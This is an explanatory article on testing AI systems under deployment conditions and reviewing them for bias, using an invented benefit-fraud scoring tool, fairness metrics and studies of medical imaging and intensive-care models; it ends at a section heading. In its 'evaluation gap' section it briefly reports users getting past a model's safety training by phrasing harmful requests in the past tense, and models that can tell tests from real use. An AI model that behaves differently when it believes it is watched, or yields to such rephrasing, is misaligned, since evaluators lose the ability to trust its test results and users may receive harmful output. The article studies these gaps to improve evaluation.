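# Testing AI Systems Under Realistic Conditions and Reviewing Them with Diverse People

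## What do realistic testing and diverse review mean?

Realistic testing of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means measuring how it performs under deployment conditions, which are the people, data, settings, workflow and users involved in its actual use. Diverse review means that people who differ in background, experience or profession examine the system and its outputs. Developers, public bodies and outside researchers use both practices to look for bias, a systematic difference between groups in a system's errors, decisions or portrayals. A system can pass its developer's tests and still treat some groups worse in actual use.

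### From training data to daily use

In an invented example, a city pays a housing benefit but has too few officers to check every application by hand. It builds a tool that scores each application from 0 to 1 for the risk that the stated income or household is wrong. The tool ranks the day's applications by score, and officers check the ones at the top.

The city's data team starts with 20,000 applications that officers investigated over the past five years, each with a verdict of correct or wrong. The team fits the model to 16,000 of them, the training data, and holds back the other 4,000 as the test set. Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, similarly defines testing data as data used in an independent evaluation to confirm a system's expected performance before release. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which many developers run their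 systems to compare them. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) calls benchmarking the de facto method of AI evaluation.

The tool may do well on the 4,000 files and still do worse in use, because those files came from the same cabinet as the training data and share its peculiarities. Officers investigated only applications that looked odd to them, but the tool scores everyone, including kinds of applicants nobody ever investigated. Clerks typed the old records and fixed obvious mistakes, while applicants now fill in a web form on their phones, and an empty income field is recorded as zero. Rent rules change in January, but the old verdicts were based on the old rules. The textbook chapter *Classification* describes this last problem more generally: a statistical model represents a population as a fixed table of cases, but real populations change, sometimes because of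 the predictions themselves. Any such difference between the data used to develop a system and the data it receives in use is called distribution shift, and it is a common cause of failure.

Two more differences between the test and the office are unrelated to the data. The first is the operating threshold, the score above which the office treats an application as an alarm. The developers reported their results at a threshold of 0.7, but a manager with idle officers sets it to 0.5. The second is how staff respond to the score. The team compared scores with verdicts on the test set, but in the office an officer sees the score before opening the file, and may search a high-scoring file harder or approve a low-scoring one with little checking. Schwartz and colleagues consider the lack of any record of how people interpret an output or act on it to be arguably the biggest weakness of benchmarks.

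The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Amazon's face recognition product on members of Congress, and it wrongly matched 28 of them to mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used a confidence threshold of 80%, when the company recommended 99% for public safety work. The ACLU replied that 80% was the default setting. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, conclude from the episode that audits should assess bias in "actual, not optimal" conditions of use. Neither the default nor Amazon's recommendation proves which threshold police departments used, so only a record of their settings could have settled the dispute.

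*AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also calls for developers to demonstrate performance in "conditions similar to deployment setting(s)". NIST's suggested actions, collected in the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, include testing in non-optimized conditions and recording how the test setting differs from the place of use. For the benefit tool, that record would be the list in the paragraphs above.

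### Measuring a difference between groups

A subgroup is a part of the population whose results the tester measures separately, such as women over 60. Suppose the city takes 1,000 recent applications from each of two subgroups, runs the tool on them, and has officers check all 2,000, whatever their score. If officers checked only the applications the tool flagged, they would not find the ones it missed.

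| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and flagged | 120 | 60 |
| Wrong, not flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Correct, but flagged | 180 | 90 |
| Correct, not flagged | 620 | 810 |
| All applications | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A "positive" here is a wrong application, so a false positive puts an honest applicant under suspicion. In hiring, a positive is a good outcome, so applicants are usually harmed by false negatives instead. The standard measures are all fractions of these counts.

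| Measure | Definition | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | share of all applications that the tool flags | 300/1,000 = 30% | 150/1,000 = 15% |
| Sensitivity | share of wrong applications that it flags | 120/200 = 60% | 60/100 = 60% |
| Specificity | share of correct applications that it leaves alone | 620/800 = 77.5% | 810/900 = 90% |
| False positive rate | share of correct applications that it flags | 180/800 = 22.5% | 90/900 = 10% |
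| Positive predictive value | share of flagged applications that are wrong | 120/300 = 40% | 60/150 = 40% |

The table omits overall accuracy because a tool that flagged nobody would score higher than this one. This tool correctly classifies 1,610 of the 2,000 applications (80.5%), while a tool that flagged nobody would correctly classify 1,700 (85%).

A score is calibrated if it matches the share of cases that turn out positive. For example, 40% of the cases that receive a score of 0.4 should be positive. Suppose the tool shows officers a 40% risk for flagged files and an 8% risk for the rest. The 40% figure is accurate in both groups. The 8% figure is close to accurate overall, since 120 of the 1,550 unflagged applications (7.7%) are wrong, but it is too low for Group A, where 80 of 700 are wrong (11.4%), and too high for Group B, where 40 of 850 are wrong (4.7%). The score is therefore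 close to calibrated for the whole population but not within either group.

So the city could correctly report that the tool catches the same share of wrong applications in both groups and that its flags are equally reliable in both, but an honest applicant in Group A could point out that honest people in her group are investigated more than twice as often as those in Group B.

Better engineering would not easily remove the conflict. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the identity behind it. Write $p$ for the share of a group's cases that are truly positive, PPV for positive predictive value and FPR for false positive rate. Then

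$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot \text{sensitivity}$$

To derive the formula, we first count the true positives among $N$ cases, which number $pN$ times the sensitivity. Multiplying by $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by all $(1-p)N$ cases that are actually negative gives the false positive rate. In Group A, where 20% of applications are wrong, the rate is 0.25 × 1.5 × 0.6 = 22.5%. In Group B, where 10% are wrong, it is 10%. If two groups differ in $p$ and the tool's flags are equally reliable in both, the false positive rates and the sensitivities cannot both match unless the flags are never wrong. The city could require a 10% false positive rate for Group A while keeping 40% of its flags correct, but sensitivity there would have to fall to about 27%. The tool would then miss 73% of Group A's wrong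 applications and 40% of Group B's.

Chouldechova worked this out for COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, answered that the label was equally reliable for both groups. In the data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so wherever Northpointe's claim held, there had to be some imbalance of the kind ProPublica reported. The arithmetic doesn't settle which measure should count, and Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. The case for watching error rates, as *Classification* presents it, is that they show who is harmed by the mistakes. A false positive from a benefit tool leaves a household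 waiting for rent money, which is a good reason to put the false positive rate near the top of the list.

### Kinds of review and kinds of diversity

A test produces counts like these. A review is broader, because people read the outputs, the form, the officers' instructions and the test results, and judge whether something is wrong. An audit is a review with a set structure and stated criteria.

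Internal reviewers belong to the organisation that develops the system and external reviewers come from outside it, but independence is a matter of degree. NIST's framework allows regular assessment by independent assessors, by internal experts who were not front-line developers, or by both. Wilson et al. (2021) examined pymetrics' candidate-screening product with the company's agreement. They call this a cooperative audit, to distinguish it from audits by employees and from outside audits that the target company does not know about. For the benefit tool, an analyst from another city department might carry out the employee audit, a university team with access to the code might carry out the cooperative audit, and a tenants' group might carry out an uninvited audit by collecting letters from people under investigation.

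Any reviewer can work before or after a system's release. Before release, reviewers can still change or stop the system with little disruption to anyone, but they have to predict how people will use it. After release, they can work from complaints, appeals and real outcomes, but by then errors have already affected some applicants. In the AI Act, "testing in real-world conditions" is temporary and happens before a system goes on the market, while "post-market monitoring" gathers experience from systems in use. NIST also calls for tests before deployment and regularly during operation.

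"Diverse" also has several meanings. In its framework, NIST asks that a diverse team inform decisions about risk, and gives as examples "demographics, disciplines, experience, expertise, and backgrounds". That list includes at least three kinds of diversity. Demographic background covers traits such as age, sex, ethnicity and disability. Lived experience means having been through the situation being reviewed, such as claiming a benefit or being interviewed about suspected fraud. Profession shapes what someone is trained to notice, so a caseworker, a statistician and a welfare lawyer will read the same file differently. A statistician from Group A may never have filled in a benefit form, and a panel with an even mix of ethnic backgrounds may consist entirely of software engineers. Evidence that one kind of diversity helps reviewers find bias therefore doesn't show that the others do.

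The wording of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) may change. According to a notice on its web edition, the framework is being revised, and the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion.

### Where the two practices came from

The idea of testing in stages comes from medicine. Drug developers begin with small groups of volunteers, move to larger controlled trials, and keep monitoring for side effects after doctors start prescribing the drug. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, compare most current AI evaluation to the controlled trial and argue that the field lacks an equivalent to the monitoring that follows. The analogy is useful but limited, because a manager can change the benefit tool's threshold at any time, whereas a drug's formula stays the same after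 approval.

Buyers of complicated equipment use a similar practice, acceptance testing, and the American military's version is unusually explicit. Congress defines an operational test, in the text on govinfo, as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" of whether equipment works for "typical military users". An assessment based only on computer modelling or simulation does not qualify, according to fedlexgraph's *Chapter 307*. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, adds in its *Realistic Operational Conditions Guidance 3.0* that testers should use typical operators and maintainers, and articles representative of production rather than special prototypes. For major programmes, Congress also bars the contractor's employees from the test, according to Justia's *Sec 4171*, but for the sake of realism they may take part to the extent that the military plans for them to operate or maintain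 the system in combat.

The third source is research that uses paired applications to study discrimination. Riach and Rich, in *Field Experiments of Discrimination in the Market Place* (2002), trace the technique to the British sociologist Daniel, who in 1968 reported sending matched pairs of actors to seek housing and jobs in England. In 1969 Jowell and Prescott-Clarke used written applications instead, answering job advertisements with pairs of letters that matched in qualifications and experience but differed in the applicant's ethnic origin. Identical letters would reveal the test, so researchers vary the style and alternate which group gets which letter to keep style from explaining the result. The method tests real employers' decisions, but usually only the first one, whether to offer an interview. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 such hiring studies, only 13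 of which followed applicants as far as a job offer. The review found substantial further discrimination after the invitation to interview.

Diverse review has roots in the same tradition. Vecchione and colleagues describe how American civic groups in the 1940s and 1950s surveyed discrimination in their own towns, with training from researchers, and how community groups helped carry out the large housing audits that federal officials sponsored in the 1970s. People affected by discrimination helped do this research. Their participation faded as studies moved to mailed and online applications, which a few academics could run at scale.

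Realistic testing and diverse review fix different weaknesses, as the benefit tool shows. A realistic test would use this month's web forms, including those from people with three part-time employers, who hardly appear in the old files. A panel that saw only the old files, however varied its members, could not notice problems with these newer forms. But the test counts a form as wrong whenever an officer recorded it as wrong. A former claimant reading the flagged forms might see that the form asks for monthly income, and that people on weekly wages multiply by four and so understate their income by about 8% every time. The table lists those applicants as true positives, so flagging them counts as a success for the tool.

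## Why can a good test result fail to hold in use?

The city's data team could test its benefit tool carefully on the 4,000 held-back files and still misjudge how well it will work for next year's applicants. The tool may behave differently on new cases, or it may treat each kind of case exactly as before but produce a different overall result because the mix of cases, the meaning of the labels or the habits of the officers differ. It is useful to distinguish these causes because a remedy for one usually doesn't fix the others.

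### The same model on a different mix of cases

Suppose the tool makes errors on 4% of applications from salaried people and on 20% of those from people with irregular pay. The overall error is each group's share of the cases times its error, added up:

$$\text{overall error} = \sum_g (\text{share of group } g) \times (\text{error in group } g)$$

If the error rate is 4% for salaried people and 20% for people with irregular pay, and 95% of the test files came from salaried people, the overall error in the test is 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 20% = 4.8%. If the web form then attracts many more people with irregular pay, so that salaried people make up only 60% of the files in use, the overall error is 0.60 × 4% + 0.40 × 20% = 10.4%. The overall error more than doubles even though the error rate within each group stays the same.

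The same formula helps explain why developers leave the larger error alone. In the test set, cutting the error for salaried applicants by one percentage point lowers the average by 0.95 points, while the same improvement for the others lowers it by 0.05. A team that tunes its model for the average therefore gains 19 times as much from each point of improvement for salaried applicants, whose error is already low. Language models have similar gaps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. A benchmark with mostly American questions would give an average near 79%. If the developer publishes each group's error separately, any buyer can recompute the average for its own population.

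Prevalence, the share of cases that are truly positive, affects how far officers can trust a flag. With $p$ for prevalence and PPV for positive predictive value,

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1-\text{specificity}) \times (1-p)}$$

Suppose half of the applications in the old files were wrong, because officers had investigated only suspicious ones, and the tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Among 1,000 of these applications, it flags 450 of the 500 wrong ones and 50 of the 500 correct ones, so 90% of its flags are right. Among 1,000 ordinary applications, perhaps only 50 are wrong. The tool flags 45 of those and 95 of the 950 correct ones, so only 32% of its flags are right. To get back to 90%, the developers would have to raise specificity to about 99.5%.

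Two groups within one city can differ in the same way. If 20% of applications are wrong in one group and 5% in another, a tool with identical error rates in both has a positive predictive value of 69% in the first and 32% in the second. Officers who treat all flags alike would be wrong for roughly two-thirds of the people flagged in the second group. This is Chouldechova's conflict in reverse, with equal error rates making the flags less reliable in one group than in the other.

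*Learning under Target Shift* (2026) defines target shift as a change in prevalence where the inputs that go with each outcome stay the same. Sensitivity and specificity then stay the same too, so the city needs only the new value of $p$ to work out how reliable its flags will be. It is doubtful that the benefit tool meets this condition, because officers picked out the blatant cases, and the tool may well catch fewer of the subtle errors among ordinary applicants.

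### When the inputs change

A tester who knows how the inputs have changed can sometimes correct an old test result without collecting new verdicts. Let $p(x)$ now stand for the share of cases of kind $x$ in the test set, $q(x)$ for their share in use, and $e(x)$ for the tool's error on them. Then

$$\text{error in use} = \sum_x q(x)\,e(x) = \sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,e(x)$$

The right-hand side is an average over the test cases, with each case weighted by $q(x)/p(x)$. In the example above, each of the 3,800 salaried files gets a weight of 0.60/0.95 = 0.63, and each of the 200 irregular-pay files gets a weight of 0.40/0.05 = 8. The tool made 152 errors on the salaried files and 40 on the others. After weighting, these count as 96 and 320 errors. The total is 416 in 4,000, or 10.4%, which is the error rate the city will see in use. When a form has dozens of fields, there are too many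 kinds of file to count by hand, so analysts estimate $q(x)/p(x)$ by comparing old applications with current ones.

The correction requires that the outcome depend on the input in the same way in the test and in use, and that the ratio have an upper limit. *Is Cross-Validation the Gold Standard to Evaluate Model Performance?* (2024) states these conditions formally. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) gives the example of two hospitals whose patients differ demographically but have the same link between symptoms and disease. The January change in rent rules breaks the first condition. The forms may look just as they did in December, so every weight is close to 1, but some of the old verdicts no longer apply. The second condition fails when a kind of case is missing from the test. If no old file came from someone with three employers,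 $p(x)$ is zero for such people, the ratio is undefined, and the test contains no errors on them to multiply.

Rare cases cause a milder version of the same problem. Since 200 files now stand for 40% of the applicants, the margin of error on the corrected figure is about 2.2 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for the original 4.8%. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) discusses a compromise in which the analyst raises the weights to a power below 1, which makes the estimate steadier but corrects less. Taking square roots of the benefit tool's weights would give about 6.5%, still well below the true figure. It would be better to collect 200 more verdicts on people with irregular pay.

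The analyst also has to know why the inputs changed. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, separate changes in the population from faults in the software that prepares the data, because the same visible shift can come from either. A jump in applications with zero income might mean that a factory has closed, or that the web form is recording blank fields as zeros. Reweighting the old zero-income files is reasonable in the first case but misleading in the second, because many of the applicants do have an income. Leest and colleagues propose reproducing the suspected change on old data with known outcomes. The city could blank the income field in some of its test files, let the software turn the blanks into zeros, and count the new errors.

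### When the model relies on the wrong cue

*Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026) repeats Geirhos and colleagues' definition of shortcuts as decision rules that work on standard benchmarks and fail in real conditions. Suppose the city's other offices used to send their suspicious files to one district office. That office's code on a form would then predict wrong applications very well. The test files come from the same archive, so the code predicts well there too, and a tool that relies on it gets a high score. Once the web form assigns everyone in the district to that office, the tool flags honest residents as suspicious because of where they live.

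Medical images contain many cues besides signs of disease that a classifier can learn. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes chest X-ray classifiers for COVID-19 that had learned to recognise the source of the image, marks left by the scanner and the patient's position instead of disease in the lungs. If most of the positive images come from one hospital and most of the negative ones from another, a classifier can tell most of them apart by recognising the hospital.

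A simple check for shortcuts is to remove the information a task is supposed to require. According to *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025), GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without seeing the images in MMMU, a benchmark of questions about images. *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025) reports that leading models also often answered medical benchmark questions correctly after the researchers had removed the image. These results show that a shortcut is available, but not that a model takes it when the image is present. *MedQA-MM* (2026), which audits medical questions of this type, warns against concluding that models never use the images. Changing only the cue gives better evidence of whether a model relies on it. For example, the city could swap the office codes in its test files and count how many flags change.

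A related problem arises when a good rule and a bad one fit the test data equally well. If two form fields, $x_1$ and $x_2$, have the same value in every old file, then $x_1$, $x_2$ and any blend $a x_1 + (1-a) x_2$ give identical scores on the test set. When the fields differ in use, the score depends on $a$, which the data did not determine. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) calls a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source.

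The researchers trained models repeatedly with the same process, varying incidental choices such as the random seed, the number that determines a model's starting values and the order of its training examples. Models with nearly equal test scores performed differently on images from an unfamiliar camera type, on different skin types and on deliberately corrupted photographs. In a language task, the correlation between a model's outputs and gender stereotypes ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 among models of similar accuracy. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have had no reason to choose the model with the weakest correlation.

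Newer work shows the same pattern. In *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading*, Boumeshed, Cherfa and colleagues (2026) trained a model four times, with different random seeds, to grade eye disease from photographs. They scored its agreement with the reference grades, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. The four runs scored between 0.873 and 0.893 on test images from the training collection, but averaged 0.410 on a second collection, with a standard deviation of 0.057. The run that scored lowest on the first collection scored above average on the second, at 0.455, though four runs are too few to conclude much from this.

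Performance gaps between demographic groups can also depend on the seed. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), six versions of a speech model that differed only in seed had gaps of different sizes. For Black speakers, whom the model served worst, the spread between runs was 2.7 times as wide as the margin of error calculated from a single run. A bias audit of one trained model therefore doesn't cover a retrained version, even one trained on the same data. A larger test set would not solve this. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) calculates that even modest underspecification makes claims based on a 1% difference between methods highly likely to be false, however many test cases there are.

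### Labels that record past decisions

So far this section has assumed that the verdicts in the test set are correct. Suppose instead that 100 of every 1,000 applications are wrong in each of two groups, and that officers, who know the first group's circumstances better, found 90 of them in that group and 60 in the second. A tool that reproduced the officers' verdicts perfectly would have a measured sensitivity of 100% in both groups, but its true sensitivity would be 90% in the first and 60% in the second. Collecting ten times as many files would make the measured figure more precise but would not correct it.

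The best-known case, which Mondal and Bhardwaj take from a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues, is an American health-care algorithm that chose patients for extra help by predicting their future costs. Cost is easy to find in billing records, but it measures the care people received, not the care they needed. Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. Correcting this would have increased Black patients' share of automatic enrolments from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm may have predicted cost well, but Mondal and Bhardwaj point out that a harder benchmark would not have turned cost into a measure of health need.

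### People who use, ignore or work around the output

A model's output has an effect only when somebody acts on it. The benefit tool flagged 60% of the wrong applications in both groups, but if officers have time to open only two flagged files in three, the office catches 40%. If they put off the files with foreign payslips, the office will catch different shares of the wrong applications in the two groups, even though the tool flagged the same share in each. The problem can get worse when few applications are wrong, because officers who find that two flags in three are false may reasonably start to skip them. Other officers may trust a score without checking it, which is known as automation bias. A clerk who has noticed that listing several employers raises the score might enter them as one employer.

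*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) expresses this dependence on people and surroundings as $B = f(M, S, C)$. The behaviour $B$ of a system in use depends on the model $M$, the scaffolding $S$ around it (such as its instructions, interface and tools), and the context $C$, which includes the users and whoever supervises them. A test of $M$ alone cannot determine $B$ unless $S$ and $C$ are fixed or make no difference.

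They also ran an experiment with 180 transcripts from three language models under four sets of instructions, one of which told the model to help users check its answers. Coders rated that help from 0 to 2. Claude Opus 4.7's rating rose from 0.42 under plain instructions to 2.00, while GPT-4o's stayed at 0.33 under all four sets. So a tester can't infer how instructions will affect one model by trying them on another. The transcripts came from set tasks, so they don't show whether real users would have checked more answers. None of the 16 existing benchmarks that Vishwarupe and colleagues audited scored whether an output helps the user verify it.

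### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" to mean that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. They give three reasons. Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are supposed to, for instance because multiple-choice questions allow shortcuts. Good scores do not guarantee good behaviour with actual users. And no set of tests can anticipate every failure, as when users bypassed a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. They add that some models can distinguish a test from real use. Their report synthesizes research published before December 2025, and its 2026 edition left out bias to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems, so it is better evidence that the gap exists than of how the gap differs between groups.

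Two of its examples illustrate the second reason. In one study, language models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. In another, models with strong benchmark results gave unsafe or ambiguous clinical answers in a set of more than 300,000 real interactions. It seems too strong to conclude from the warmth study, as Bengio and colleagues do, that some harms appear only in use, because the researchers found those errors by comparing models in an experiment, and a developer could have run a similar one before release.

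Mondal and Bhardwaj analysed 28 cases, nine each from education and health care, six from software engineering and four from law and civil rights, and found three recurring failures. Evaluators measure what is convenient instead of what matters, as when cost stood in for need. They mistake short-term success for lasting benefit, as when students do better with an AI tool and nobody checks what they can do without it. Or they rely on an average that hides how one group fares. The example closest to the benefit tool is SafeRent, a company that scores prospective tenants. Its score allegedly ignored housing vouchers, which cover about 73% of the rent on average, and was disproportionately low for Black and Hispanic applicants. SafeRent denied wrongdoing but agreed to stop issuing automated approve-or-decline recommendations for voucher holders in certain circumstances for five years.

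Mondal and Bhardwaj's list is a good catalogue of ways to fail, but it can't be used to estimate how often good test results fail. They describe no search procedure and no rule for including a case. According to the caption of their table, every system in it scored well and then failed, so there are no successes to count against the failures. The entries also vary in quality. The one on automation bias describes a "valid concern" but doesn't measure any particular system, and the one on ignored alarms rests on a 2014 study of intensive-care monitors, although the paper is about generative AI. The paper also gives the number of cases inconsistently, as 28, 25 and 24 in different places.

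### The case for controlled tests

Defenders of benchmarks point out that a fixed set of cases lets different laboratories repeat a test and compare models directly. If every office tests with its own forms, thresholds and staff, a result from one is weak evidence about another, and nobody can tell which of two tools is better. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that comparability matters but reply that the field often puts it ahead of validity. To keep some of both, they propose holding the scaffolding fixed and reporting which model, scaffolding and context the result applies to. Mondal and Bhardwaj also want to keep benchmarks for tracking capabilities and for quick rounds of development. For systems with serious consequences, they call a good score necessary but not sufficient.

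Controlled tests can also isolate causes, which real use rarely allows. When Boumeshed and colleagues tested their eye-disease model on the second collection of images, its sensitivity for disease that needs referral fell from 92.7% to 35.0%. That drop alone did not show a clinic what to repair, so they reset the model's cut-offs using labels from the new collection, and agreement rose from 0.455 to 0.583. Badly placed cut-offs explained part of the loss, but not most of it. Next they ran the same model on the same images without a step that enhances contrast, and agreement fell to 0.326. A clinic whose software skipped that step would lose accuracy for a reason unrelated to its patients. The experiment could not separate differences between the images from differences in how the two collections defined the grades.

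Testers should choose a test that fits their question. D'Amour and colleagues recommend several types of stress test, including measuring results by subgroup, testing on shifted data, and comparing results for pairs of inputs that differ in one respect. Three other methods are closer to actual use. External validation tests a finished model on data from a place that was not involved in building it. A silent trial runs the model on live cases but hides its outputs from the people making the decisions. In a pilot, the outputs affect a limited number of real cases.

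| Kind of test | Question it can answer | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | Which model does better on the same cases? | Whether those cases resemble the place of use |
| Results by subgroup | Does the average hide a group with more errors? | Groups with few or no test cases |
| Changing one thing at a time | Does this cue or processing step matter? | Causes that nobody thought to vary |
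| External validation | How much does performance change at a new site? | Which mechanism caused the change |
| Silent trial | How does the model do on current inputs and prevalence? | How staff respond to the output |
| Pilot | What happens when people act on the output? | Rare errors, and outcomes that nobody follows up |

All six can miss a wrong label, because each normally compares the model's output with what the office has recorded as true. To find such errors, the city would need someone other than the original officers to establish the real income and household of a random sample of applicants.

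## How did accuracy and fairness change in new hospitals and police searches?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested how well thousands of chest X-ray models performed at new sites. Accuracy carried over well, but fairness often did not, so a buyer can't assume that a developer's figure for the gap between groups will hold at a new site.

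### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

In the main experiment, the researchers trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 357,167 X-rays from Boston. Each model answered one of four yes-or-no questions: whether an X-ray showed an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, or no disease. The researchers trained a model for every combination of these four tasks with four attributes (age, sex, race, and sex and race together), six training methods, 12 settings and three random seeds. One method minimised the average error. Others gave more weight to small groups, or penalised a model if its internal features revealed which group a patient belonged to. The researchers then tested the models on five outside collections: one from Stanford, two from Bethesda in Maryland, one from Alicante in Spain and one from Hanoi.

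The researchers measured fairness as the gap between two groups in the rate of the error most likely to leave a sick person untreated. For the three diseases, they used the false negative rate, the share of sick patients the model misses. For the "no disease" task, they used the false positive rate, because a false positive there means the model labels a sick patient as healthy. Gaps reached 30 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. The researchers also froze each model's internal features and trained a simple classifier to predict the patient's group from them. The more accurate the classifier was, the larger the model's fairness gap tended to be, with correlations from 0.59 to 0.82 in the five reported examples.

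The corrective training methods worked well on the Boston data. With ordinary training, the false negative rate for enlarged hearts differed by 20 points between the oldest and youngest patients, and some of the corrected models closed that gap while staying about as accurate. However, on the "no disease" task, models with smaller error gaps between groups had larger differences in calibration, a conflict similar to the one Chouldechova described.

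Models that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate on the outside collections, in all 16 combinations of task and attribute. Fairness was much less predictable. The correlation between a model's fairness gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere was negative in five of the 16 combinations, and positive but below 0.5 in three more. For fluid around the lungs, with age as the attribute, the correlation was 0.98, so a hospital that picked the fairest model in Boston would have had nearly the fairest one elsewhere. For collapsed lungs, with sex and race as the attribute, it was −0.50, so models that treated Black women and white men most alike in Boston tended to treat them less alike elsewhere. Fairness carried over reasonably well in half of the combinations, but a buyer couldn't tell from the Boston gaps alone whether it would do so in a new case.

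Only one of the outside datasets, Stanford's, recorded patients' race, so every result about race comes from moving the model from one American hospital to another. The researchers also used each dataset's labels to choose a new operating threshold for it. A hospital that installed the model without adjusting it would keep the old threshold, and its fairness gaps could be larger or smaller than those reported.

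To find out where a new gap comes from, Yang and colleagues split it into parts. If $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the changes in the error rates of two groups after the move, then

$$\text{gap at the new site} = \text{gap at home} + \Delta_1 - \Delta_2$$

When one "no disease" model was moved from Stanford to Boston, its rate of false all-clears rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 points for men. The gap between women and men, which had been close to zero at Stanford, grew to 3.2 points.

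They also tested eight rules for choosing a model when a developer has only its own data. Across 42 combinations of outside collection, task and attribute, they compared each rule's choice with the model that turned out to be fairest on the outside collection. Choosing the model with the smallest fairness gap on the developer's own data did worse than choosing the one whose features revealed least about the patient's group. The reported p-value for this difference, about 10⁻⁹⁴, is far smaller than 42 comparisons could produce. The calculation seems to have counted 1,000 resamples of the same results as separate observations, so the p-value greatly overstates the certainty. Choosing the model whose features reveal least about the group is still worth trying, except where the group trait affects the disease, as sex does in breast cancer.

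### Intensive care, CT and MRI

Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, used a much simpler type of model to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. Its inputs were 12 vital signs and laboratory results, the patient's age, and whether the stay was for planned surgery. They trained a version at each of ten large American hospitals and tested each version at the others. They measured accuracy by the AUC (area under the curve), which here is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a patient who dies than to one who survives. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

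The median AUC across all pairs of hospitals was 0.80. AUC fell by a median of only 0.018 when a model was moved to another hospital, although models from the hospital with the most patients typically lost 0.087. The share of deaths the models missed differed by a median of about 9 percentage points between minority patients (African American, Hispanic and Asian patients, counted together) and everyone else, and either group could have the larger share. As in the X-ray study, a model's accuracy did not predict its fairness.

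Much of that 9-point gap could be chance, though. Each test used 1,631 patients. If 6% died, a test had about 100 deaths, perhaps 20 of them among minority patients. With so few deaths, a model that missed a quarter of them in both groups would still typically show a gap of around 7 points by chance. When Singh and colleagues pooled hospitals by region and tested on 5,000 patients, the median gap fell to 4 points, which is also roughly what chance would produce at that size. For models moved from the Midwest to the West, the gap was 6.4 points, with a 95% interval from −7.7 to 17.4. Pooling clearly improved calibration, but the study is weak evidence about the size of the racial gaps. A hospital may need more than 1,631 patients to have enough deaths in each group to measure such a gap.

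More recent imaging studies report fairly small losses in performance. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, searched for papers published between January 2022 and June 2025 and found six that tested a CT or MRI model on both internal and external data. AUC fell by a median of about 0.03. Two models from 2025 performed almost as well on external data. The sensitivity of a commercial tool for finding prostate cancer fell from 96% to 95% and its specificity from 68% to 67%, while the accuracy of a classifier for cancer that had spread to bone fell from 92.3% to 91.1%. A neck fracture detector had the worst result, with specificity falling from 94% to 70% on older trauma patients.

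In the four studies that reported both measures, sensitivity fell in three, while specificity rose in two and barely changed in a third. These results don't support Suleman and colleagues' conclusion that specificity suffers most. The only large drop in specificity came from the neck study, which had just 50 patients without a fracture, and it amounted to about 15 false alarms where three would have been normal. The reviewers did not collect results by demographic group, so their review doesn't show whether fairness held up. They also cite an earlier review of 86 radiology algorithms, 81% of which lost accuracy on outside data, nearly a quarter of them by 0.10 or more in AUC. Their own six papers are too few to show that newer models do better on outside data.

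### Sepsis alerts and eye screening

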